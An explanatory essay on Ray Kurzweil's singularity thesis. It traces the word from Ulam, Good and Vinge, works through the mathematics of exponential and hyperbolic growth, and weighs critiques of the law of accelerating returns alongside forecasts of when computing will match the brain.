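# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun

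## Where the word "singularity" comes from and what it means

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast and so deep that life afterward would be fundamentally different. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, puts it around 2045 and expects people to merge with machines far more intelligent than they are. Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have said that the singularity has begun or is close, but they do not all mean what Kurzweil means. Speakers variously use the word for technical progress that keeps speeding up, a point past which nobody can foresee events, or a process in which AI designs ever better AI. Whether the singularity has begun depends heavily on which meaning a speaker intends, and confusion over the word began long before today's AI industry existed.

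### The history of the word to 2005

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the textbook example, y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Astrophysicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give infinite density. Around that centre lies the event horizon, a surface of finite size from which no light escapes, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within it. Writers on technology have borrowed both the idea of a quantity that grows without limit, as in 1/x, and the separate idea of a limit on what an outsider can know, as with the event horizon.

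The word "singularity" entered the discussion of human history through *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a friend who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence, so nobody can tell whether the word was his or von Neumann's, though Kurzweil later attributed it to von Neumann. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. It directly follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose their curiosity about science altogether, which would change human affairs in a very different way.

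The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed it from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the step up from human ability might be short. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, he considered it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he thought it would be valuable only if it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

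Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, joined Good's idea to the word. He used "technological singularity" in a magazine article in 1983 and took the subject up again in a novel in 1986, but the text that later writers cite most is a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

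- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, do the same;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only one of the four routes is AI in the usual sense. Vinge suspected that the human-computer route might be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

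Vinge based his timing mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of the routes depend. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if critics of machine intelligence were right, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people assumed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate design work as it grew more complex. The world would then have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

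Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought existing models of the world would fail once superhuman intelligence appeared. His claim was more about people's ability to predict the future than about the speed of progress. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only an excess of new technology.

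Kurzweil moved the emphasis back to progress as a whole. He was an inventor known for his work on text recognition, speech recognition and electronic music synthesis; he holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation and became a principal researcher at Google. In his 2005 book, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Vinge had read the sentence from Ulam's memoir as describing ordinary progress. Kurzweil also quoted it, but took it to mean that human progress is exponential.

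Vinge and Kurzweil also differ about what would happen to people. Vinge feared that superhuman minds might push them aside, while Kurzweil expects people to become those minds. In his view, the singularity would look like a break in history only to humans who had not enhanced themselves. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend so radical a shift. That is close to Vinge's meaning, but it fits a little awkwardly with the book's many forecasts for specific dates.

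People already disagreed about how long such a transition would take. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", which is over in a very short time, from a "soft takeoff", which takes years. He listed Kurzweil's book under the soft kind and added that people in a soft takeoff might not even agree on when it began or ended.

### Three senses that can come apart

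By 2007 the mix of meanings had become a nuisance to people working on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and people who judge the future by their own past will underestimate how much will change. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive.

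Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the "event horizon" school. "Prediction horizon" is a plainer name, since no black hole is involved. Its core claim is that technology will soon produce minds better than human ones, and that the future they make will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

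The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. It argues that intelligence has always produced technology, so if technology can now raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits a physical limit.

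According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong claim about the prediction horizon. The forecast also contradicts the strong claim about the intelligence explosion, because progress should depart from the old trend once faster minds are doing the work.

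Even the modest versions could each be true without the others. Computing, medicine and energy could all improve faster every decade for a century while machines remained no more than good instruments in human hands. Change would then accelerate without an intelligence explosion or any superhuman mind to make the future hard to predict. Vinge's biological route might produce a few people far cleverer than anyone alive today. We might be unable to guess what they would do, but each new generation of them would need decades to grow up, so each round of improvement would be slow and technology at large might keep its old pace. An intelligence explosion could follow a long stretch of flat progress if one lucky discovery about algorithms set it off. It could stay inside the computers for some time while factories and drug trials ran at the usual speed. Its outcome could even be foreseeable in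 broad terms, just as a spectator who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still expect it to win.

Evidence for a singularity in one sense gives some support to the others, since cheaper computing makes it more likely that somebody will build a mind greater than ours. But each such inference needs an extra step. A chart of falling chip prices is direct evidence that one technology is accelerating, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether AI can improve AI.

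Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies and researchers often define it differently, so a claim to have reached AGI means little without the speaker's definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Speed alone might not make an AI superintelligent. Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand subjective years, would reach any human insight.

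Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. Using AI to write code for the next model is not yet recursive self-improvement, however much it speeds up the work, if people still choose the direction and check the results. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an intelligence explosion, because progress may become very slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. It does not strictly require AGI, since a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could start the process.

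### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People discussing a singularity often confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, because the two look alike on a graph. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 4 after 20 years, 1,024 after a century and about a million after two centuries. Its value is finite on every date, however distant.

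If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25), the total time never exceeds 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two decades. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting value and about a week remains. After twenty, it is more than a million times its starting value and about ten minutes remain.

| Years elapsed | Doubling time fixed at 10 years | Doubling time halves each time |
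|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

The right-hand column follows the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. This is the function 1/x again, with x as the time left. The columns differ because exponential growth increases a quantity by the same percentage every year, while in hyperbolic growth the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so when the quantity doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too.

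A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee that growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take 10 years, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the intervals keep getting shorter, but their sum eventually passes any total, so the formula never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's claim is roughly of this type. He holds that information technologies often show "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, and he says explicitly that the rates stay finite. His singularity is the stretch where the curve looks nearly vertical. On a plain exponential curve, though, changing the scale of the axes moves the steep part to another decade, so the shape alone cannot give a date such as 2045. Setting a date also requires an outside comparison, for instance with the human brain.

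The formula for hyperbolic growth does supply a date, on which the growing quantity would become infinite. A real process never reaches infinity, so it must depart from the formula before then. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a famous example in *Science*, titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it put the number of people on Earth at roughly 179 billion divided by the years remaining until late 2026. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the reasoning by contrasting people with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions. People can also think, and von Foerster's group supposed that a larger population, by working together, would improve its own conditions and so grow faster still.

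The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper itself gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve was more serious, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to fail only around 1993. For 2016, ten years before the predicted date, the formula gave a population of about 18 billion. The actual population was about 3 billion when the paper appeared and has only recently passed 8 billion.

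Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism may be unfair to von Foerster himself. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, takes the closing discussion of von Foerster's paper as a sign that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population in check before the date arrived.

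The formula matched two millennia of data and then three decades of new data, but it broke down about 33 years before the date when it gave an infinite population. The trend had to break by that date, though the formula didn't show how. Population growth slowed without a catastrophe. A technology on a hyperbolic path might slow down as well, but it could double ten times first, which would still be a thousandfold increase.

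## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case for accelerating change rests on his law of accelerating returns. If the law holds, technical progress will keep speeding up for most of this century, whichever inventions come next. The word "law" overstates its standing, because Kurzweil offers a generalisation from historical data and an accompanying theory. The data and the theory have different weaknesses.

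### What the law states

Kurzweil (2001) begins *The Law of Accelerating Returns* with biological evolution, in which he sees each stage speeding up the next. The first cells took billions of years to develop, while the main animal body plans appeared within tens of millions. He views technology as a continuation of the same process. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, then used those computers to design better ones. He concludes that both the rate of progress and the "returns" (speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power) rise exponentially.

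Investment creates another feedback loop, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The growth rate itself should therefore increase. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives the example of the computer industry, which consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had annual revenue of more than a trillion dollars by the time he wrote.

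Kurzweil accepts that no single method, or "paradigm" as he calls it, can improve forever. Rabbits in a new habitat, similarly, multiply exponentially only until they run short of food and space. A paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off as the method nears its limit. His main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. But he argues that as one method stalls, researchers and investors turn to another, which begins a new S-curve. Successive S-curves can together produce exponential growth even though each one flattens.

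Kurzweil also expects the next method to arrive in time because a successor is usually already in use in some niche before the old method fails. He makes this point in a fuller statement of the law, which he reissued in *celebrating*, a web page for his book's fifteenth anniversary (Kurzweil, 2020). For example, engineers spent the 1950s shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, but by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

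In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says the law makes the general rate of innovation double every ten years and the power of information technologies double about every year. Over 30 years, the first would grow eightfold and the second about a billionfold. Nearly all of his good measurements are of information technologies.

### The mathematics

Kurzweil works through the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book. V stands for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He begins with two assumptions, in which c₁ and c₂ are constants:

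- V = c₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge;
- dW/dt = c₂V, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. V also grows exponentially, at the same rate.

Kurzweil thought that the historical data rose faster than this, so he added spending on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially by itself: N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to both computing power and spending, then dW/dt = c₂NV. The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which also rises exponentially. The solution has one exponential inside another:

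W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is what Kurzweil means by double exponential growth. If knowledge grows at a constant 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, it increases about 22,000-fold in a century. If the growth rate instead starts at 10 percent and doubles every decade along with spending, knowledge increases over the century by a factor with more than 600 digits, and no real quantity could keep growing that way for long.

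In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil aims for the same result but doesn't reach it, because his last formula raises a constant to the power of t and then raises the result to the power of t again, which gives an exponent of t². This produces faster than exponential growth, but the growth rate rises by an equal amount each year rather than by an equal percentage. The appendix corrects this error.

Both the exponential and the double exponential give a finite number for any date, so the law contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil agrees, writing in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" and that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole.

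His equations do resemble others that reach infinity. If dW/dt = W^a, any value of a above 1 makes W infinite at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a simple solution in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), which shows that a can be only slightly above 1. With a = 1.1 and W starting at 1, W becomes infinite at t = 10. At t = 9 it has reached 10 billion, while an ordinary exponential (a = 1) has reached about 8,100.

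Kurzweil considers such equations in the appendix but rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason shows only that such growth must eventually break down, as von Foerster's population curve did. His equations also don't match his explanation of them. He argues that people spend more on computing *because* computing has improved, but in the equations spending grows over time regardless of computing power. If spending rose in proportion to computing power instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W² and the model would reach infinity.

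The model could also overestimate growth. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects, as when a better circuit and a better processor design both speed up the same computer. But if each new idea is harder to find than the last, the exponent a falls below 1 and growth becomes slower than exponential. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law is relevant here, and even more relevant to the argument for an intelligence explosion.

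### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted illustration of the law is that the 21st century will contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this on the slower of his two speeds, in which the general rate of innovation doubles every decade. Ten doublings would multiply the rate by 1,024, so each year around 2100 would hold about a thousand years of progress at the 2000 rate.

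Kurzweil does not show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The same method gives 20 years of progress for the 20th century and 100 years for the 25 years after 2000, and both figures appear in the book. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total for the 21st century is about 14,800 years.

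The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his books, thinks Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil had written that the world would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years and then the same again in seven. Bess continues the halving to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. After fifteen rounds, about 27 years on, as much technical change as in the whole 20th century would take place in about eight hours.

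This reading does not follow from Kurzweil's stated assumption, although his wording invites it. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive amounts of progress equal to 20 years at the initial rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals shrink more and more slowly, and the eight-hour century does not arrive until the 2140s. Bess has treated exponential growth as hyperbolic. His broader point still holds, because a century of invention in eight hours is as hard to believe in 2145 as in 2030.

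A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring a "year of progress". The figure of 20,000 years restates the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so it is no better supported than that assumption.

### Computing power per dollar

The best evidence for the law is the price-performance of computing, or how much calculation a fixed sum buys. For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century by their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars. They range from the electromechanical machines of the early US censuses through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies, but price-performance was improving long before integrated circuits.

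On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, where each step up multiplies the value by ten, exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's points curved upwards. By his reckoning, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fitted a double exponential to the data, and the appendix prints the formula. It gives these values:

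| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 0.9 years |

The first three rows describe data that Kurzweil had when he chose the formula. The last is a forecast, which can be roughly checked against current hardware. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to the company's specifications. That is about 100 trillion per $1,000 in 2000 dollars, and Kurzweil's formula gives 500 times as much.

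That comparison may be too harsh. Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that his figures from 2000 onwards refer to the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. AI programs can use much less precise numbers, and Nvidia rates the same card at about 3,350 trillion 4-bit operations per second under favourable conditions. That is about a sixteenth of the formula's figure.

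Measured from the formula's value for 2000, price-performance has doubled about 15 times in 25 years for ordinary arithmetic and about 20 times for 4-bit arithmetic. The formula predicts 24 doublings, while a plain exponential at the pace of 2000 would have produced almost exactly 20. The exponential therefore seems to have held up fairly well, at least for the arithmetic that AI uses, but the second exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, did not continue. One graphics card is a crude gauge and leaves out the rest of the computer, but the choice of product is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

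The most recent step looks weaker still. Nvidia's previous top consumer card, the RTX 4090, came out in October 2022 at $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. At their launch prices, the two cards offer almost the same performance per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. Advertised AI performance per dollar roughly doubled, but Nvidia quotes it for 8-bit numbers on the older card and 4-bit numbers on the newer one. Buyers did get more useful AI computing for their money, largely because engineers had found ways to use less precise numbers. Kurzweil could fairly count that as innovation, since he chose price-performance over transistor counts to capture ingenuity at every level of design.

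### The graph of milestones

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a plot that covers a much longer period. It shows how long ago important events in the history of life and technology happened against the time from each event to the next. The origin of life came two billion years before the first complex cells, while the personal computer came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

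Since anyone could choose events that form a line, Kurzweil repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in details and produce a thicker line with the same slope. He treats the scatter as noise around a real trend.

The collection came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who has become one of the law's most persistent critics. Modis (2012) acknowledges its defects in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One list reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Modis pooled 302 events, found 28 clusters and treated the clusters as milestones of roughly equal importance.

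A more basic problem is hindsight. Modis points out that people know more about recent events and find them more important, and that fewer events stand out the further back they look. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it mattered as much as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He suggests, as a devil's advocate, that fading memory alone could account for the whole pattern.

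For example, a historian might list one great event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between these events shrink tenfold each time and form a straight line on Kurzweil's graph. A historian who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000. Combining fifteen lists does not correct this, because modern people wrote all of them and shared errors do not average out.

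The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium, his online book in progress. Kelly noted that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the present, which implied that the singularity was already happening. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the graph in 1800 and found a singularity then.

Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a straight line this way when the time axis is logarithmic. He wrote that the only point of the graphs was that evolution and technology have accelerated. That is a much smaller claim, and few people would deny that technology changed more between 1900 and 2000 than in any century of the Stone Age. But if the graphs show only that some acceleration has occurred, they cannot support a doubling every decade or a forecast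 for this century.

The milestones do not follow the kind of curve that the law predicts. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the gaps in Modis's list into a rate of milestones per year and found an almost perfect fit to a hyperbola, 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the time of Christ, one per century around 1830, and an infinite rate in 2029. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil explained mathematical singularities a few pages after printing a graph that has one, without noticing the connection. Taken at face value, the graph contradicts Kurzweil's insistence that growth rates stay finite. If hindsight produces the pattern, one would expect the singularity to fall close to the compiler's own lifetime.

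Modis's data also yield forecasts, which are less open to hindsight. In the 2012 chapter, he estimated the change each milestone brought from the time until the next one, then fitted two curves to the estimates. Under the exponential curve, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022. Under the S-curve, where growth was already past its peak, they would come in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three milestones due under the exponential trend had appeared, and suggests that the one expected around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI and related fields.

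Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts AI as the latest of fourteen human milestones and dates it to 2023, 14 years later than the exponential forecast for that milestone and 10 years earlier than his own earlier forecast. Korotayev's hyperbola also fits poorly, because it gives between three and four milestones from 1995 to 2023, while Modis counts one.

Modis still believes that acceleration is coming to an end. He expects the next milestone around 2050 and thinks it will add less novelty than AI has. His own dates are ambiguous evidence for this view. The last four gaps between milestones in his table are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the gaps are still shrinking, though more slowly than in earlier centuries. The test also depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone.

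### Knees and ceilings

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. Kelly's essay includes a demonstration by Philip Winston. He drew a curve that looked vertical at its right-hand end, then extended it by ten years. The part that had looked vertical now looked flat, and a new part looked vertical.

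In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded the mathematical point but defended the idea of a knee by pointing to social effects. The computer network that became the Internet grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, three more doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million and changed ordinary life, though the curve had the same shape both times. The reply is reasonable, but it defines the knee by a technology's effect on society, so a forecaster can locate one in advance only by knowing how much of the technology it takes to transform the world.

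Modis accepts this meaning of "knee" but uses it to argue against Kurzweil. He argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, which resemble exponentials only in their early stages. An S-curve is visibly below the matching exponential by the time it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. He also judges that a process rarely has much effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. So if a technology is already transforming the world, its remaining growth is at most about 14-fold. He finds this pattern in US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a microprocessor.

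The argument assumes what it needs to prove, that today's level is already a sizeable fraction of the ceiling. Early data cannot distinguish an S-curve with a distant ceiling from an exponential. For example, Modis expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of eight from the 3.1 billion in Intel's 2012 Poulson processor. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, 67 times as many, though it is a different kind of chip and a very large one, made of two joined pieces of silicon.

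### Whether a successor always arrives

Kurzweil's argument requires a better method to be ready whenever an existing one reaches its limit. His equations don't guarantee this; in them, the constants c₁ and c₂ continue from one method to the next. Computing has made four such transitions, which is encouraging, but four cases are few, and Kurzweil chose computing partly because it had succeeded, which leaves out methods that reached their limits without a successor.

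Kurzweil acknowledged the gap in his reply to Kelly. He wrote that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that methods to support it are available and will not run out, and he devoted long passages of his book to candidate methods. In 2001 he thought it was obvious that the sixth technology of computing would be circuits built in three dimensions, like the brain, instead of on flat chips. These circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over when transistors stopped shrinking.

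Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon as the standard material for processors. But Kurzweil also expected massively parallel machines in the style of the brain, and those did arrive. The RTX 5090 gets its speed from more than 20,000 small processing units working at once. This continued progress gives some support to his general confidence that engineers will find ways to sustain it, but less to his ability to predict which ways will work.

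Modis also objects that a chain of S-curves may itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were no more to find. Italy built its railways in three waves. Waves are shorter near the start and end of the larger curve than in the middle, so rapid turnover can mean that a field is taking off or that it is nearly exhausted. Kurzweil sees shortening product cycles as a sign of acceleration, while Modis estimates that a technology whose products change three times as fast as they once did is about 87 percent used up.

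Kurzweil acknowledges that matter and energy can support only so much computation. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach this limit in the current century, though it would become an issue within a couple of centuries. The physical limit may well be that distant, but cost, energy supply or a shortage of good ideas could end the exponential growth in computing much sooner.

Slowing population growth is another possible limit. Modis observes that yearly additions to world population peaked in 1997 and that his curve of complexity lags population growth by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. If population growth drives complexity, fewer additional people would mean less innovation, though Modis says the match does not prove causation. Kurzweil answers any limit of this kind by arguing that machines will take over the inventing. In the 2005 book,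 he considers the objection that change must eventually become too fast for humans to follow, and replies that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will let the trend continue. For the later part of the century, his law therefore depends on machines improving their own designs, which is the central idea of the intelligence explosion.

### From computing to all technology

Even a perfect record in computing would not show that the law holds for technology as a whole, but Kurzweil has some evidence that it does. In 1990, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. If output doubles every year, the rest takes only 13 or 14 more years, and the genome project did finish slightly ahead of schedule. Kurzweil also found exponential trends in data storage, communications and the number of computers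 on the Internet. According to the 2001 essay, wireless communication capacity was doubling every 10 to 11 months.

Almost all of these technologies store, move or read information. Engineers can represent a bit with less and less material, and making the parts smaller improves speed, cost and energy use together. Houses, meals and aircraft can't shrink in the same way because they have to stay roughly in scale with the people who use them. Demand for improvements can also run out. Modis notes that buyers no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, which early users of either would have found hard to imagine.

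Energy is a good counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that innovation in general doubles its pace every ten years. In Modis's data, coal was the world's main source of energy from about 1870 to 1950, and oil overtook it only as the car matured. Nuclear power then grew unusually fast in the 1970s until public opposition slowed it. Each change took decades, and the later ones were not dramatically quicker than the earlier ones. Kurzweil's evidence for the ten-year doubling comes largely from the milestones, and the way they were selected is problematic.

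Kurzweil replies that the distinction will disappear. In an essay on the 2020 anniversary page, he argues that the raw materials in a camera or a clock are worth a few pennies and that the rest of its value lies in the knowledge that went into it. He expected knowledge to account for practically 100 percent of a product's value by 2030, when nanotechnology and AI would let people make almost any physical product by downloading the right software. Factories that can do this do not exist in 2026. Until they do, a trend in the price of calculation applies to medicine, energy or construction only to the extent that calculation limits their progress.

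## Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029 and merger by 2045

The law of accelerating returns describes only the pace of progress, so Kurzweil needs a target to predict a date, and he uses the human brain. He estimates how many calculations the brain performs each second, then looks for the year when ordinary buyers can afford that much computing. He expects researchers to find the software soon afterwards, largely by studying the brain. By 2029, he expects a machine to pass a strict Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with the machine and a person cannot tell which is which. He predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied their intelligence so much that he calls the result the singularity.

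The early steps use measurements that anyone can check. The later ones depend on devices that nobody has built.

### The price of a brain

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives two estimates he had made by 2005. A program that reproduced what each region of the brain does, without copying its cells, would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. One that simulated the important details of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹, a thousand times as many.

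Kurzweil based his forecasts on the lower figure. He pointed to working models of single brain regions, such as Lloyd Watts's model of part of the auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds. He wrote that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform. Nobody had a comparable model of the regions that handle language or planning, so the reduction was a guess for most of the brain.

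Kurzweil's price formula predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, but by his own later figures this was too optimistic. In June 2024 he said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, about one seventy-fourth of the predicted amount. That October he said Nvidia's new B200 chip provided half a trillion per dollar, a twentieth of the predicted amount. In his 2024 book, he says that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2030.

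In 2001 he argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by relatively few years. The size of the shift depends on how fast prices fall:

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Doubling every 16 months from the B200 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one brain, lower estimate) | 2023 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁹ (one brain, higher estimate) | 2031 | 2043 |
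| 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 2049 | 2074 |

If Kurzweil has underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the delay would be eight years under his formula and thirteen at the recent pace. With the higher estimate, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's only shortly before his predicted singularity.

But human-level AI could arrive before the hardware to run it costs $1,000. At the B200's price, hardware that performs 10¹⁹ calculations per second costs about $20 million, which a large AI company can easily pay. The $1,000 threshold is a forecast of when such hardware becomes cheap, and it leaves out the cost of training the AI.

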